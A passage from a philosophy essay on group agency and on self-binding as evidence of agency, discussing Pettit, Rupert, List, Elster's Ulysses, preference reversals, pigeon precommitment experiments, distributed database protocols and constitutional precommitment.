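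A useful test would give a single agent only one piece of the work, such as the financial projection. If the agent still ignored the possible harm, the way the managers divided the task would explain much of the result. If it raised concerns, the cause would more likely be how the agents treated one another. Reading the finished proposals would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because a plan that nobody questioned may look the same as one whose critics had been dropped from the emails.

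## Whether observing a group from outside is enough

Pettit thinks outside observers of human groups face a more general limit than someone who sees only the AI consultancy's finished proposals. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), he distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent. One is how it deals with its impersonal surroundings, as when the kitchen robot copes with bottles of different shapes. The other is how it deals with agents who talk to it, make agreements with it and expect it to keep them. Both kinds can help show that a person is an agent, but he argues that in practice only the second can establish that a group is one.

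### Pettit's dilemma

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever a group does, it does through members who have minds of their own.
2. If the members' private attitudes explain a pattern in the group's behaviour, we don't need a group agent to explain it.
3. If their private attitudes do not explain the pattern, we can believe in it only if the members have committed themselves to words spoken in the group's name.
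4. Therefore, only evidence of dealings with the group as a speaker can establish that it is an agent.

One of Pettit's cases is the market. A market for bread, for example, can look as if it wants to keep the price close to the cost of baking. If one baker charges more, others undercut him, and if flour becomes more expensive, the price rises to match. This continues even after half the bakers have retired, so the pattern has both situational and internal robustness. But the individual bakers' desire for customers and the individual customers' desire for cheap bread are enough to explain it.

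Another case is an ambulance driver who finds cars blocking every road she tries. If a football match has just ended, the other drivers are just going home. But if they have no reason of their own to be on those roads, and more of them appear each time she turns back, she should doubt that the pattern will last, because nothing would make the next driver join in. It would be easier to believe that the pattern would last if she learned that the drivers had all agreed to follow instructions broadcast in the name of some organisation.

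### What a group's word rules out

Pettit calls a group conversable if it can state its attitudes and make promises through spokespersons, and then live up to them. To explain what this involves, Pettit compares reporting an attitude, avowing it, and promising to act on it. Suppose Nadia tells her neighbour that she intends to sell her car on Friday, but then keeps it. If she was only reporting her intention, as she might report somebody else's, she can say that she was mistaken about her own mind or that she has since changed it. If she avowed the intention, she gave up the first excuse, and if she promised to sell the car, she gave up both.

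| | "I was mistaken about my intention" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Report | available | available |
| Avowal | ruled out | available |
| Promise | ruled out | ruled out |

With fewer excuses, Nadia has more to lose if she doesn't act as she said she would, so her neighbour has more reason to believe her.

On Pettit's account, a spokesperson's words create a group's attitude when the members accept those words as settling how they will act for the group, so the group cannot merely report its attitudes. If a chief executive announces that her company intends to replace a faulty boiler, the company cannot later say she was mistaken, because it had no earlier intention for her to be mistaken about.

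A company can also make promises, because it may gain enough from being trusted to stick to its intention. Pettit limits this to intentions, since a company's beliefs should follow evidence it does not control. It could not, for example, promise to go on believing that its boilers are safe. Where everyone expects companies to respect property, a company that trades without objecting has in effect promised to respect it, even if it never said so.

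Spokespersons sometimes get things wrong. A press officer may say that her firm has dropped a supplier on the same day the purchasing department renews the contract. Either she had no authority to speak about suppliers or the firm is not keeping its word. An observer can't tell which without knowing how the firm gives people authority and what its staff do next, so a statement alone is weak evidence.

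On Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how a collective could do this unless it were already an agent. One possible answer is that each person separately agrees to follow a common voice. The first statement in the group's name would then not be evidence of a group agent, but evidence would build up as the members acted on such statements.

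### Groups that cannot speak

Pettit counts ant colonies as agents, but they are an exception to his conclusion because nobody can talk to a colony. He calls them organic agents, comparing the ants to cells in a body, and reserves the term "group agency" for groups of people. The dilemma therefore applies only to groups whose members have rich private attitudes. For a colony, outside evidence, such as how it chooses between nests, has to be enough.

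This exception is also a problem for the second premise. Simple rules followed by each ant may explain everything a colony does, and neurons may explain everything a person does. If explaining a whole through its parts always made it unnecessary to treat the whole as an agent, neither colonies nor people would be agents. Pettit could reply that neurons have no beliefs or desires, and that ants have none rich enough to compete with the colony's. But he would then need to say why explanations that mention the members' attitudes, in particular, leave no room for attitudes of the group.

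### The redundancy objection

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert imagines that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires a woman called Sally. She receives a letter, an office key and money from the company's account. Committee members voted to hire her, somebody wrote the letter, and people in human resources talked to one another. Rupert holds that these facts explain everything that happened to Sally, which leaves nothing for an intention of Microsoft's own to explain.

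One objection is that the same reasoning would eliminate Sally's mind, because her neurons could explain her behaviour. Rupert replies that each of us has first-person evidence of having a mind, but he relies more on a difference between the two explanations. Psychology captures patterns in behaviour that would look disordered if described in terms of neurons. But the explanation of Microsoft's behaviour through its staff is already psychological, so attributing an intention to Microsoft adds a mind that the explanation doesn't need.

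Rupert makes the same argument about foraging animals. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, about 80 per cent of the animals tend to gather at the first site. Individual behaviour can explain this pattern, even though the population seems to have solved the problem of sharing out the food. A single great tit divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site. If a hundred great tits each make 80 per cent of their visits to the first site, about 80 will usually be there, and neither a bird nor the flock has to work out the proportions for the whole group.

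On this view, Microsoft can still be truly said to intend to develop an operating system. The average American family had 3.14 members in the 2000 census, although no family contained 0.14 of a person. Rupert thinks facts about Microsoft's staff could similarly make the sentence about its intention true. He also doubts that companies are built enough like minds to count as having them. A person's actions end in movements of her body, whereas a company's end in the actions of people who make decisions themselves. He allows that an automated factory might be an exception, and concludes only that nobody has yet produced good evidence for group minds.

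Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that leaving out the group makes an explanation simpler. If simplicity depends on how many kinds of thing an explanation mentions, a company's intention adds no complexity, because it is the same kind of thing as a person's intention. It does increase the number of intentions, and scientists sometimes care about number too. Wolfgang Pauli, for example, explained the energy missing from beta decay by one new particle, although a million lighter ones would have fitted the data. Sprevak and Statham argue that neither number nor elegance counts against group minds. But even if an extra intention adds little complexity, one still needs a reason to include it.

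### Explaining the same event twice

One reason is that an explanation in terms of the group may contain information that an explanation in terms of its members leaves out. Frank Jackson and Pettit made this point in 1990 in their work on "program explanation". Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. One molecule started the crack by striking the glass, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. In their terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack that the molecule produces.

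Microsoft's plan could explain Sally's job in the same way. If one member of the committee had been ill, a colleague would have taken his place, and if Sally had refused the offer, the committee would have written to the next candidate. We could not learn this from a list of who voted and who posted the letter. In 2009 List and Peter Menzies went further, arguing that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. If the votes had been slightly different, Sally would probably still have got the job, but without the plan there would have been no job. By this standard, the plan caused her to be hired, rather than the exact pattern of votes.

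Pettit helped to develop a good reply to his own second premise. The members' attitudes can produce every step of what a group does while a feature of the group explains why it would have happened anyway. This does not show that the feature is an intention. A market is not an agent, yet competition among bakers explains cheap bread in the same way, because if one baker had not cut his price, another would have.

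Rupert could answer that the plan is only what Microsoft's staff believe and want. Whether we can still attribute it to the company depends on what explanations are for. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if we cannot make sense of an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because we need it to explain what we observe. Economists treat firms as maximising profit, and students of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game, but treating the pedestrians in a street as a single agent does not help explain what they do.

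Rupert asks whether a complete explanation through the members exists, while List asks whether a social scientist could do without the group. They could both be right about Microsoft. Nobody could find out what all its employees believe, but those beliefs might still explain everything it does. List's question is more useful for predicting what a company will do. But practical need alone would not settle Rupert's question, which is about what exists. List himself treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in.

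### Organisations that keep silent

The third premise allows outside observation to establish more than Pettit's conclusion suggests. Suppose police watch lorries that smuggle cigarettes. When a checkpoint opens, the lorries change roads, and when some drivers go to prison, new ones take over the same timetable. Wages explain why each driver drives, but not why their routes fit together so well. If Pettit is right that only a common voice could make this credible, the police can infer that there is one, and therefore that the organisation is a group agent, even though it has never spoken to them.

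Pettit's conclusion leaves some room for outside observation, because he accepts indirect evidence of dealings with a group and is concerned with what works in practice. But it is hard in practice to rule out that the members are each acting for their own reasons. All the drivers might be avoiding checkpoints because they listen to the same radio station, for example. To rule that out, the police would have to learn what the drivers know and want, perhaps by blocking the station's signal for a day.

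Even if the police intercepted instructions to the drivers, the instructions might all come from one boss. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could form a group agent by accepting a single spokesperson's decisions. Pettit admits that such a group may be just one individual who has gained power by getting others to carry out his wishes. He is more confident about groups that construct their own voice, for example by revising majority votes that conflict, because no single member could have supplied that voice ready-made.

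Lewis-Martin argues in *The Normativity of Group Agents* that a group's goals come from its organisation rather than its statements. A group's organisation and surroundings determine what it must do to survive. A clothing company that depends on cheap foreign labour may lobby against laws that would restrict outsourcing, whatever it says about workers' rights. A group can also adopt goals that do not help it survive. For example, a fast-food chain can close on Sundays because of its founders' religion, as long as it can afford the lost sales.

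Lewis-Martin's account gives an outside observer something to look for, and it works for beehives as well as firms. It works less well for a club that raises money for a playground and plans to disband when the playground opens. The club consistently pursues a goal that will end its existence, and its founding statement would be a better guide to that goal than anything it needs to survive.

### When language models speak for a group

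Pettit's test relies on speech because a person normally speaks for a group only if the other members have agreed to act on what that person says. A language model may speak for a group of models without any such agreement. Suppose twenty AI agents buy supplies for a chain of hotels, and one of them answers messages from suppliers. It can promise to pay within ten days and apologise when the payment is late, because it learned from text that contains many such messages from companies. It could write the same messages even if the other nineteen agents never saw them.

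List compared Dennett's intentional stance with Alan Turing's imitation game as tests for whether a system is an agent or has intelligence. In Turing's game, a machine does well if an observer cannot tell its written replies from a person's. List expected systems that did well on one test to do well on the other. The hotel agents could do well only on the imitation game. Their spokesperson might imitate a company perfectly, but a supplier who relied on its promises would predict the group's payments badly.

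An experimenter could test whether the promises affect the rest of the group by having the spokesperson promise payment in ten days when the agents normally take thirty. She would let the promise reach the other agents in half of the trials and intercept it in the other half. If they paid early only when they had received it, they would be acting on a promise made in the group's name. If they paid early in both halves, the promise would have made no difference. She could then replace the spokesperson with a fresh copy, or give some agents a reason to delay payment, and see whether the group still paid by the promised date.

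Such an experiment would make speech good evidence again, but only because it tests how the agents act on what they say. One agent might still be giving all the orders, so the experimenter would have to check how the group arrives at its promises. It is also unclear whether Pettit's first premise applies to these agents. If they have no aims beyond their instructions, they may be more like ants than employees, and how they respond to prices and shortages could be better evidence than what they say.

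List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. A company whose press office issues warm statements that no other department reads would fail the experimenter's test, just as the hotel agents might.

### Seeing agency too readily

People attribute goals on very little evidence, even to things that don't speak. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people, who fought, chased each other or hid.

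The students were right to detect a purpose, but it belonged to the filmmakers, Heider and Simmel, who had planned the movements, and not to the triangles. Similarly, an ambulance driver who meets three traffic jams in a row may feel that the traffic is against her. If somebody is blocking her, it may be one person who controls the traffic lights.

Rupert begins by observing that English speakers naturally say that Microsoft intends something or that England wants to keep the pound. He treats this only as a reason to ask whether groups have minds. List gives some weight to everyday speech but also draws on the theories of social scientists. Neither would accept a strong impression as sufficient. The ambulance driver could guard against being misled by her impression by writing down, before the next junction, what she would expect if the traffic were trying to stop her and what she would expect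 if everyone were going home, because afterwards she could make almost any traffic jam fit the first explanation.

### Whether the United States is conscious

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes an argument about group consciousness that people can easily confuse with one about agency. He addresses materialists, who hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different. Schwitzgebel argues that they should then accept consciousness in aliens whose parts are spread out in space, and so, probably, in the United States, whose parts include its people.

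Some of Schwitzgebel's reasons also bear on group agency. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), he lists self-monitoring, complex information processing and sophisticated goal-directed behaviour among the criteria the United States meets. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he adds that the country reports on and criticises itself, as when a government publishes unemployment figures or an inquiry into its own mistakes.

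Whether a group is conscious is a separate question from whether it has goals or agency. List's conditions for agency do not require consciousness, and Rupert sets conscious experience aside to avoid making his case against group minds too easy. Schwitzgebel's argument cannot establish that the United States has goals, because he uses its goal-directed behaviour as a reason to think it is conscious. Anyone who agrees with Rupert that the citizens' minds explain all of that behaviour would reject this reason.

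In 2012 Schwitzgebel left open how to respond to the argument. One could accept that the United States is probably conscious, give up materialism, or become more sceptical about this way of doing metaphysics. One could also look for a good reason to keep materialism and deny the conclusion, as Kammerer does in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). A materialist who denies that the country is conscious could still hold that it wants to prevent a war, and could test this by checking whether it keeps its treaties when its president changes.

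## What self-binding is and why it is evidence of agency

People can limit their own later choices, much as a president who signs a treaty limits what her successors can do. The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. When he heard the song, he signalled them to let him go, but they tied him tighter, as he had told them to, and rowed on.

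The philosopher Jon Elster used this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) as his model of self-binding, or precommitment. According to *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), Elster wanted to show that people who need such devices can still be rational. He described Ulysses' predicament as "being weak and knowing it". A perfectly rational sailor could have listened to the song and sailed past, while a man ruled entirely by his desires would have drowned.

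Elster listed five criteria instead of giving a strict definition. As a test of agency, self-binding needs four conditions:

1. The system predicts that it will otherwise act badly, judged by its present goals.
2. It acts now to limit its later options.
3. It does so because of that prediction.
4. The limit holds when the temptation comes.

The third condition excludes lucky accidents. A smoker who refuses to buy more cigarettes binds himself, but one who leaves her pack at home by mistake does not, though she may smoke just as little that day. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster called limits "incidental constraints" if they help people who did not choose them for that reason. He admitted that he had overlooked the point in 1979, when he described periodic elections as the electorate's way of binding itself.

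Elster thought that a decision to limit one's own later choices holds only if it starts some causal process in the outside world. Someone who has often failed to give up smoking has little reason to trust one more resolution. *Restricting Temptations* reports two experiments that support this view. People chose a larger, later reward more often when they could rule out a smaller, sooner one in advance than when they had to resist it by willpower. Those with the weakest willpower tended to benefit the most.

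The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned whether a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend meets Elster's requirement. The friend will use her own judgement at midnight about whether to return the keys, so she is not a mechanism. Rothwell replies that what matters is the drinker's lack of control at midnight, and Ulysses also relied on other people's judgement.

The limit also doesn't have to make the bad choice impossible. Elster's smoker can tell his friends that he is giving up. He can still smoke afterwards, but he will hear sarcastic comments if he does. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons committed themselves to a larger, later reward by choosing a situation in which taking a smaller, sooner one would be punished. They occasionally took the smaller one anyway. An observer should therefore ask how much less often the system fails with the limit than without it.

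### Other ways of losing options

Giving up options, even for a long time, is not enough for self-binding. The females of many hornbill species wall themselves into a tree hole before they lay their eggs, leaving only a slit through which the male passes food, and may stay inside for weeks. The wall keeps predators out, but it does not protect the female from a bad choice she would otherwise make.

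Habit can also look like self-binding from outside. Suppose a man walks home by the river every night and so never passes the casino. Then a flood closes the path. If he took it out of habit, he may now walk past the casino or go in. If he chose it because he knows he gambles, he will look for another route that avoids the casino.

Ordinary planning usually adds options. Someone who saves £20 a week for a bicycle gives up small pleasures now so that she can buy more later. Elster did not count an act as self-binding if the later options included all the earlier ones. Delaying gratification doesn't have to involve binding either. A child who leaves a marshmallow on the plate can still eat it, but she would bind herself by asking her father to lock it in a cupboard.

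In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied people who limit their own options to influence others. A general might burn the bridge behind his army so that the enemy sees he cannot retreat and decides not to attack. This deters the enemy only if they know about it, whereas Ulysses' ropes would have restrained him even if the Sirens had known nothing about them. If the general also expects to lose his nerve, burning the bridge can both deter the enemy and restrain him, and it will restrain him whether or not the enemy knows.

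### Why preferences reverse

The Sirens' song was magic, but time alone can turn a good plan into a temptation. Suppose somebody can have 5 units of a reward on day 10 or 10 units on day 13, and values each at:

value = A/(1 + D)

Here A is the size of the reward and D is the number of days she still has to wait. Her preference changes as follows:

| | 5 units on day 10 | 10 units on day 13 | Preferred |
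|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 10/14 = 0.71 | larger |
| Day 8 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 10/6 = 1.67 | neither |
| Day 10 | 5/1 = 5 | 10/4 = 2.5 | smaller |

This is a preference reversal, a change in which option she prefers caused only by the passage of time. If she wants the larger reward, she has to bind herself before day 8, because after that she would refuse to. On day 0 the larger reward is worth 0.26 more to her, so she might accept a small inconvenience to secure it. By day 10 the smaller reward is worth 2.5 more to her, and she would have to overcome that difference to choose the larger one. Elster similarly required that binding oneself meet less resistance than the later choice would have.

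The reversal depends on how the formula discounts delay. If each day of waiting took 20 per cent off a reward's value, the three extra days would always reduce the 10 units to the equivalent of 5.12 (10 × 0.8<sup>3</sup>). The larger reward would be worth slightly more than the smaller one on days 0, 8 and 10, so she would have no reversal to guard against.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed the problem in the 1950s. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) singles him out among the economists who had discussed precommitment. In *Specious Reward*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (1975) explains that Strotz noticed people often change their preferences over time without learning anything new. Strotz suggested that value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Ainslie proposed that this curve is a hyperbola, like the formula above, and tested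 the idea on animals.

In one such test, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981, *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*) let six pigeons choose between two keys. One key gave brief access to grain after a delay, and the other gave longer access that began four seconds later. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so a bird could not reach its next meal sooner by choosing the earlier grain. As the experimenters increased the delay before the brief access from 0 to 12 seconds, all the birds switched to the longer access.

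In people, such reversals may have other causes. Somebody who prefers $50 today to $100 in two years may doubt that the $100 will arrive. *It will be worth it, in the end* attributes reversals to limited attention. A person who can look only so far ahead may overlook some of the later benefits of eating carrots instead of bacon. For the test of agency, the cause matters less than whether the system can predict the reversal.

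### Reversals in a system of consistent parts

A system can reverse its preferences even if none of its parts does. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, compared four computer models that learn from rewards, and only one could precommit. That model averages the values from many small learners. Each learner takes a fixed percentage off a reward for every unit of delay, and the percentage differs from learner to learner.

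Two learners are enough to show how this works. Suppose the patient one keeps 90 per cent of a reward's value for each day of delay and the impatient one keeps 30 per cent. With the same two rewards as before, they give these values:

| | Day 0: smaller | Day 0: larger | Day 10: smaller | Day 10: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient learner | 1.74 | 2.54 | 5 | 7.29 |
| Impatient learner | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5 | 0.27 |
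| Average | 0.87 | 1.27 | 5 | 3.78 |

The patient learner always prefers the larger reward and the impatient one always prefers the smaller, but the pair's combined preference changes over time. On day 0 both rewards are so distant that the impatient learner hardly values either, so the patient learner decides the outcome and the pair can lock in the larger reward. Shefrin and Thaler had already modelled a person as a kind of organisation in which a far-sighted planner has to control a series of short-sighted doers.

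### Pigeons that bound themselves

In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave ten pigeons a chance to bind themselves. A bird got a small amount of food at once if it pecked a key, or a larger amount later if it left the key alone. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials.

Ainslie then gave the birds an earlier chance to peck a key of a different colour. If they pecked it, the tempting option never became available and they had to wait for the larger reward. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this key.

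The birds might have pecked the early key because they liked its colour, or because they pecked whatever lit up. Ainslie checked this by changing the key so that pecking it no longer prevented the later temptation. The birds then stopped pecking it. In his *Annotated Bibliography*, he describes the learning as robust even though only a minority of the birds achieved it.

In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) found that pigeons always preferred two seconds of grain at once to four seconds of grain after a four-second wait. In an earlier choice, the birds could either keep both options or restrict themselves to the larger reward. They kept both options when little time separated the two choices, but gave up the smaller reward when the gap was long enough. The reversal formula predicts this pattern.

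The three birds in Ainslie's experiment clearly limited their later options, and the limit held, but it is much less clear that they predicted anything. A bird could learn from experience that pecking the early key led to more food than leaving it alone. At that point, with both rewards still some way off, it also valued the larger one more, so ordinary learning from rewards would be enough to make it peck. Ainslie writes on his website, Picoeconomics, that the birds "presumably have no insight into their impulsiveness". Kurth-Nelson and Redish likewise allow that a system could precommit without anticipating a reversal in its preferences, and they consider it unknown how far precommitment depends on insight.

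The experiment therefore supports the second and fourth conditions but not the first and third. An experimenter could look for a prediction by changing how likely the system is to fail and seeing whether its binding changes too. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* describes a related test on people, who could commit themselves to a larger, later reward or leave the decision for 28 days. The researchers estimated each person's risk of changing preference in the meantime. Non-smokers committed more often when their risk was higher, while smokers responded less to the risk.

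The result for non-smokers was only just distinguishable from no effect. It also does not show whether they consciously foresaw a change or had a vaguer sense that the decision was risky. But the study comes closer than the pigeon experiment to testing whether a system binds itself because it expects to fail.

### What natural selection cannot do

Elster thought that waiting, stepping back and self-binding were marks of intention because natural selection cannot do them. In his account, selection works on one mutation at a time, and a mutation spreads only if it is an improvement now. Selection therefore cannot forgo a small improvement to wait for a larger one, or take a loss for what it will make possible. An agent can do both because it can represent the future. It can also restrict its future options if it does not trust how it will act then.

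Suppose brown moths leave an average of 100 eggs each and green moths would leave 130, but brown moths can evolve into green ones only through a mottled form that leaves 90. Selection will tend to remove the mottled moths, but a breeder who wanted green moths would breed from them.

Biologists have described several ways a population can get from brown to green after all. Sewall Wright argued in 1932 that chance could carry a small population through a less successful state, an idea already familiar when Elster wrote. In a large population, a few mottled moths might survive long enough for one of their descendants to turn green. The climate might also change and make the mottled form the best for a century.

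These possibilities refute the claim that evolution never goes downhill, but Elster's contrast still holds. The mottled moths would survive just as often if green moths left only 50 eggs, because green moths don't affect what happens before they exist. The breeder would stop keeping mottled moths as soon as she learned that the green ones were no good. An observer who has seen only a loss followed by a gain can't tell these cases apart without changing what comes after the loss.

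Another objection is that selection can produce animals that wait. A squirrel buries nuts in autumn and eats them in winter. Selection could have favored this behavior at every step, because ancestors that buried a few more nuts could have left more offspring in each generation. The squirrel need not foresee winter. Ainslie argues on Picoeconomics that animals other than humans do well in the long run by obeying instincts that reward them right away. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared squirrels on liquid food in cages with hard floors. When he gave them nuts, they made the movements of digging a hole and covering it, although there was no soil.

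Elster accepted that animals sometimes use indirect strategies, but he thought these were tied to particular situations, whereas people can use them in new ones. A single act of restraint is therefore weak evidence of agency. If a squirrel on a hard floor hid its nuts under a blanket, then found a different hiding place after another squirrel raided the blanket, we would have more reason to think it was providing for later.

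A harder objection is that Elster's contrast depends on selection keeping no useful record of what worked before. Past selection may shape how organisms develop so that new mutations tend to produce useful combinations. Watson's networks similarly learn from the solutions they have visited and later reach better ones. Such a system can make detours that are better than random without representing where they lead, so detours are weaker evidence of intention than Elster supposed. Self-binding remains stronger evidence if an observer can show that the system gave up an option because it expected to misuse it, since Watson's networks do nothing of that kind.

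### Fuses and databases

Engineers have built systems that meet the conditions on a loose reading. A household fuse contains a thin wire that melts if the current gets too high, breaking the circuit before the cable in the wall can overheat and start a fire. The wire cannot mend itself, so the current stays off until somebody replaces the fuse. One could describe the circuit as giving up its ability to carry current to prevent its own later failure.

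But the fuse responds only to the current passing through it now. An engineer predicted that the cable might burn and chose a wire that would melt first. If she had chosen too thick a wire, the cable would burn, and the circuit contains no prediction that this would contradict.

Databases are a more difficult case because they make something very like promises. Suppose a bank moves £100 from an account on one computer to an account on another. If the first computer deducts the money and the second crashes before adding it, the £100 disappears. Many databases prevent this with a procedure called two-phase commit:

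1. A coordinating computer asks both computers whether they can make the change. Before answering yes, each saves the details to disk so that it can finish the job even after a crash. Once it has answered yes, it may no longer cancel by itself.
2. If both have answered yes, the coordinator tells them to go ahead. Otherwise it tells them to cancel.

If the coordinator crashes after both computers have answered yes, keeping the promise may mean leaving the accounts locked until the coordinator recovers, even while customers are waiting to use them. Either computer could unlock its account at once by cancelling, but the other might already have received the order to go ahead.

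Paxos, a procedure devised by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, lets a group of computers agree on something even if some of them crash. Suppose five computers have to agree which of them will be in charge, and a proposal needs three acceptances. Every proposal has a number. Before making one, a computer must get at least three of the five to promise to ignore any proposal with a lower number. Each computer that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any, and the new proposal must name the same computer as the highest-numbered proposal reported.

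Suppose computers A, B and C accept proposal 1, which puts A in charge, and then A and B crash. A later proposer can still get promises from C, D and E, but C will report that it accepted A, so proposal 2 must also name A. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so a later proposal cannot overturn an agreement. If instead only A and B had accepted proposal 1 when C, D and E made their promises, those three would have to refuse it if it reached them late, and it could never get a third acceptance.

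Computers running two-phase commit limit their later options in advance, and the limits hold when another machine fails. But the limits are the same whether the network fails every hour or has not failed for ten years. The protocol's designers foresaw that machines would crash and worked out which limits each should follow. The computers carry out that plan without predicting their own behavior.

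### Whose prediction it is

Self-binding is therefore evidence that a system is an agent only if the system itself makes the prediction. It has to represent how it is likely to act, and its binding has to depend on that representation. The fuse and the databases don't meet this condition because their designers made the prediction. Ainslie's pigeons learned from their own experience, but they may not have predicted anything.

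Suppose a bank's computer network records that its scheduling program cancels backups at the end of every month to make room for the payroll. Before the next month ends, the network gives control of the backups to a machine that the scheduler cannot overrule. If engineers then double the network's capacity, so the scheduler no longer needs to cancel backups, the network stops handing over control. An engineer could have produced the same behavior in ordinary months with a rule that locked the backup settings on the 28th, but that rule would have kept locking them after the upgrade.

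Someone still had to write the program that examines the records, and, as with past selection, it matters how much the designer supplied. A designer who gives the program a list of ten kinds of failure and a ready-made restriction for each has done most of the predicting. The prediction is more plausibly the program's own if it can find kinds of failure that nobody listed and work out suitable restrictions.

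Requiring the system to think of everything unaided would be too strict. Even Ulysses would fail that test, because the goddess Circe had warned him about the Sirens and told him to use the wax and the ropes. But he understood her warning as a prediction about himself, and he acted on it. If she had later told him that the Sirens had left their island, he would have had no reason to let anyone tie him up.

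## Whether a collective can bind itself

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress to restrict freedom of speech, so a majority can't silence its critics just by voting to. Many writers have compared such limits to Ulysses' ropes. Rothwell quotes the American senator John Stockton, who in 1871 described constitutions as "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Friedrich Hayek thought of a constitution as Peter, while sober, binding Peter when drunk.

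According to *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza compared a person's precommitment with a state's. One of his examples was ancient Persia, where even the king could not repeal an established law. He took it from the Book of Daniel, in which officials who envied Daniel persuaded King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone except himself for thirty days. Daniel prayed anyway. Darius spent the rest of the day looking for a way to save him, found none, and had him thrown to the lions. The law bound Darius, but he had not foreseen any weakness of his own; it was his officials who foresaw what he would want to do and used his law to stop him.

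### Binding other people

Elster came to think that constitutions are often more like Darius's law than like Ulysses' ropes. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits much of this change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He added that even Ulysses constrained others, since he stopped his rowers' ears with wax.

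He also wrote that society has "neither an ego nor an id". He thought that one part of a person can plan ahead and restrain the rest, whereas no group of citizens has a natural claim to play that role for the others.

Suppose the boat club that paid £60 to get its own raft back now requires all three votes for any further swap. Every member has lost money and gives up some power under the rule, so it is natural to say that the club has bound itself. But suppose two members had passed the same rule earlier, just after outvoting the third to swap the raft for a dinghy. The third member would have been stuck with the boat he liked least.

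A constitution that lasts for generations raises the same difficulty. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no society can make a perpetual constitution. He allowed that each generation might bind itself, but the First Amendment, ratified in 1791, now restrains only people who had no part in ratifying it.

Ronald Dworkin held that a political community's act is also the act of a citizen who voted against it, much as a team's victory belongs to a player who contributed nothing. If so, the American people of 1791 and of today could be one collective that bound itself. But this reply assumes that the community is a single agent, which is what an observer of group agency wants to find out. An observer who relies on it to call the First Amendment self-binding can't then use the amendment as evidence that the United States is an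 agent.

Stephen Holmes instead compared constitutions to the rules of grammar, which enable people to speak, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) that, for Holmes, a collection of individuals becomes a collective agent only when it settles on a common way of making decisions. On this view, a first constitution helps to create the agent, so it can hardly be that agent's precaution against its own weakness, though later amendments might be.

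### Undoing the knots

Unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, a country can usually undo the constraints it places on itself. Under Canada's general amending procedure, for example, the federal parliament can change the constitution with the agreement of at least two-thirds of the provinces, together containing at least half the population.

Elster argued that a constitution nobody can change may become a "suicide pact" when circumstances change, but allowing changes makes it less useful for preventing a society from destroying itself. A society also has almost nothing outside itself that could hold it to its commitments. He mentioned the International Monetary Fund as a possible exception, but even the Fund can only increase the penalty a government faces for breaking a commitment.

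The economist John Kay finds it paradoxical that governments with vast powers are often weaker because they cannot bind themselves. A king who can cancel his debts whenever he likes, for instance, will have trouble borrowing.

Rothwell thinks that the objection takes the ropes too literally. A government can ignore its constitution, just as Elster's smoker can keep smoking after telling his friends that he is giving up, but its citizens and foreign allies may treat the breach as serious. Her reply works only if somebody does object. Madison warned in 1788 that written limits on power were "parchment barriers" if nothing else defended them. An observer therefore learns more by asking what consequences a government would face for breaking a rule, and who would impose them, than by asking whether the rule could be changed.

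### When the later majority simply disagrees

Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, raised a different objection. Ulysses was calm when he gave his order and enchanted when he tried to cancel it, so the original order clearly deserved more weight. But a majority that entrenches a law and a later majority that wants to repeal it may both be calm, well informed and sincere. As Kis summarises the argument, only the number of people holding each view has changed, and this is no reason to treat the earlier opinion as the community's real one.

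In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust Ulysses before he hears the song or while he is hearing it. They had been warned about the song and had wax in their ears, so it could not sway them. But citizens arguing about an entrenched law have all heard the same speeches, and each side may think the other has been misled.

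Waldron did not deny that whole communities sometimes panic. But panics are short, so he thought a delay would be enough. A parliament could require a second vote six months after the first. A delay might also help tell weakness from disagreement. If support for a measure collapses during the delay, the first vote probably expressed a passing temptation, but a majority that still supports it ten years later has changed its mind.

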